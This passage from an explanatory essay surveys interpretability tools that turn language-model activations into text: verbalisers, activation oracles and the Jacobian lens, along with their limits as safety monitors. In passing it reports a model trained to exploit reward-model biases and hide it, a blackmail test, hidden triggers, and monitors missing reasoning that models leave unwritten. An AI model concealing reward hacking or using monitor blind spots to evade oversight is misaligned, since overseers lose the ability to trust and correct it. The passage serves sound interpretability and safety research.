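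This error arose in the model's own processing, unlike the altered discs in Othello, which researchers planted in the activations. If the state meant "this user's first language is Russian", and nothing in the English prompt supported that, the model misjudged the user and acted on that misjudgement. But the state could also have been a plan to reply in Russian, which would have been inappropriate rather than false. The training history fits both readings. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. In those examples, a state that tracked the prompt's original language would have been accurate and so helped predict the reply, but a bare tendency to answer such prompts in Russian would have helped too. To distinguish the two readings, researchers could strengthen the state and ask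 the model which language the user grew up speaking, while instructing it to answer in English.

The verbaliser's descriptions might also come from information in its own weights rather than in the activation. For a test of auditing, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it did so. The descriptions sometimes named the study, even for ordinary prompts, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. The verbaliser already had this information because it started with the audited model's weights. However, verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. The choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much if the descriptions came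 only from the verbalisers' weights.

### Answers to questions and words on the tip of the tongue

Activation oracles, named by Karvonen and colleagues, are language models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. Researchers train them on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, take an activation from the conversation, and ask the oracle how the assistant will engage the user. The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from trained verbalisers did better on new kinds of question than one built directly from Opus 4.6, but rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess from the question. If asked whether the user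 is Russian, it can answer "yes" because the question makes that plausible, whereas a verbaliser has to bring up Russian without being asked.

A third tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the model's own vocabulary. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens estimates how much a small change in an activation would raise or lower the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts. If a direction raises the score for "boat" by 0.9 in one text and not at all in nine others, its average effect is 0.09. If it raises the score by 0.5 in all ten, the average is 0.5. The average is therefore higher for words that the model is ready to use in many contexts. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research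 means for the future of AI*, compares these to words on the tip of the tongue.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a few such directions at a time. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The researchers inferred that training a model on what it would say if interrupted should change how it acts when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even in conversations where it wasn't asked. Removing the new directions mostly undid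 the improvement.

The J-lens avoids the problem of swapped words. A direction is named "cat" because it makes the model more likely to write "cat", so a wrong name would show in the output. But this only establishes which word the model is ready to write. In one experiment, the lens showed "damn" when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes such a word as being on the model's mind, but the readiness to write "damn" could come from something like frustration or from having learned that people write it after failing. A list of words also has no grammar, so it doesn't show whether the model plans to deceive someone or suspects that it is being deceived.

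The original lens handles only single tokens and gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that an improved version, the J++ lens, more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### Distinctions with no human equivalent

All these tools produce human language, so they would fail on a state whose content human language can't express. *Xeno-Interpretability*, published in September 2026, argues partly on mathematical grounds that models may contain such states. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions could in principle be put in a numbered list. The states of an idealised model have too many possible properties for any such list. If some of the states are numbered too, one can define a property that state 1 has exactly when description 1 is false of it, state 2 has exactly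 when description 2 is false of it, and so on. No description on the list matches this property, because each one differs from it on the state with the same number.

The argument shows that any fixed list leaves out some property, but not that people could never describe that property, since the definition just given describes it. The same argument applies to grains of sand, whose possible arrangements have more properties than any language can name, so having unnamed properties isn't evidence of having thoughts we can't express. The important question is whether a trained model uses any of these properties, and *Xeno-Interpretability* accepts that this is an empirical question.

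A description of practical length can hold far fewer bits than an activation. For example, an activation of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 64,000 bits, while a 500-token description from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most 500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits. Most of the difference may be noise or detail that the model never uses, and so may most of the 20–40% of variation that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. But low reconstruction scores don't show which of the missing details are noise and which the model relies on.

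Failure to translate a state also doesn't show that it is untranslatable. A model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other techniques can detect it and a person could describe it easily. People can also understand a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, as *Xeno-Interpretability* notes, but English speakers can learn the distinction from a few examples. If researchers can find a state, sort the cases in which it is active and predict its effects, they have much of what they need to coin a word for it. A state would be beyond human understanding only if people couldn't learn to apply that word, perhaps because the state depended on thousands of weak cues at once.

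Davidson's 1974 argument against untranslatable conceptual schemes supports a more radical reply. He thought that our reason for treating something as a language is that we can translate much of it. Without any translation, we would have no grounds for saying that a state has content rather than merely effects. This argument is persuasive when we can't translate any of a model's states. It is weaker when we can't translate a few states in a model we otherwise understand, because the states around them could give us reason to think that they also have content. Teleosemantics allows untranslatable states to have content, but the derived view rules this out because it holds that a state nobody can interpret has no content.

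### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and giving more weight to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

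Lindsey says this is urgent because what models write down is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as this continues.

Natural language autoencoders can miss suspicions that a model states openly. In the blackmail test, their descriptions revealed suspicion in fewer conversations than the model's own writing did, apparently because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside an openly stated suspicion didn't express it. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.
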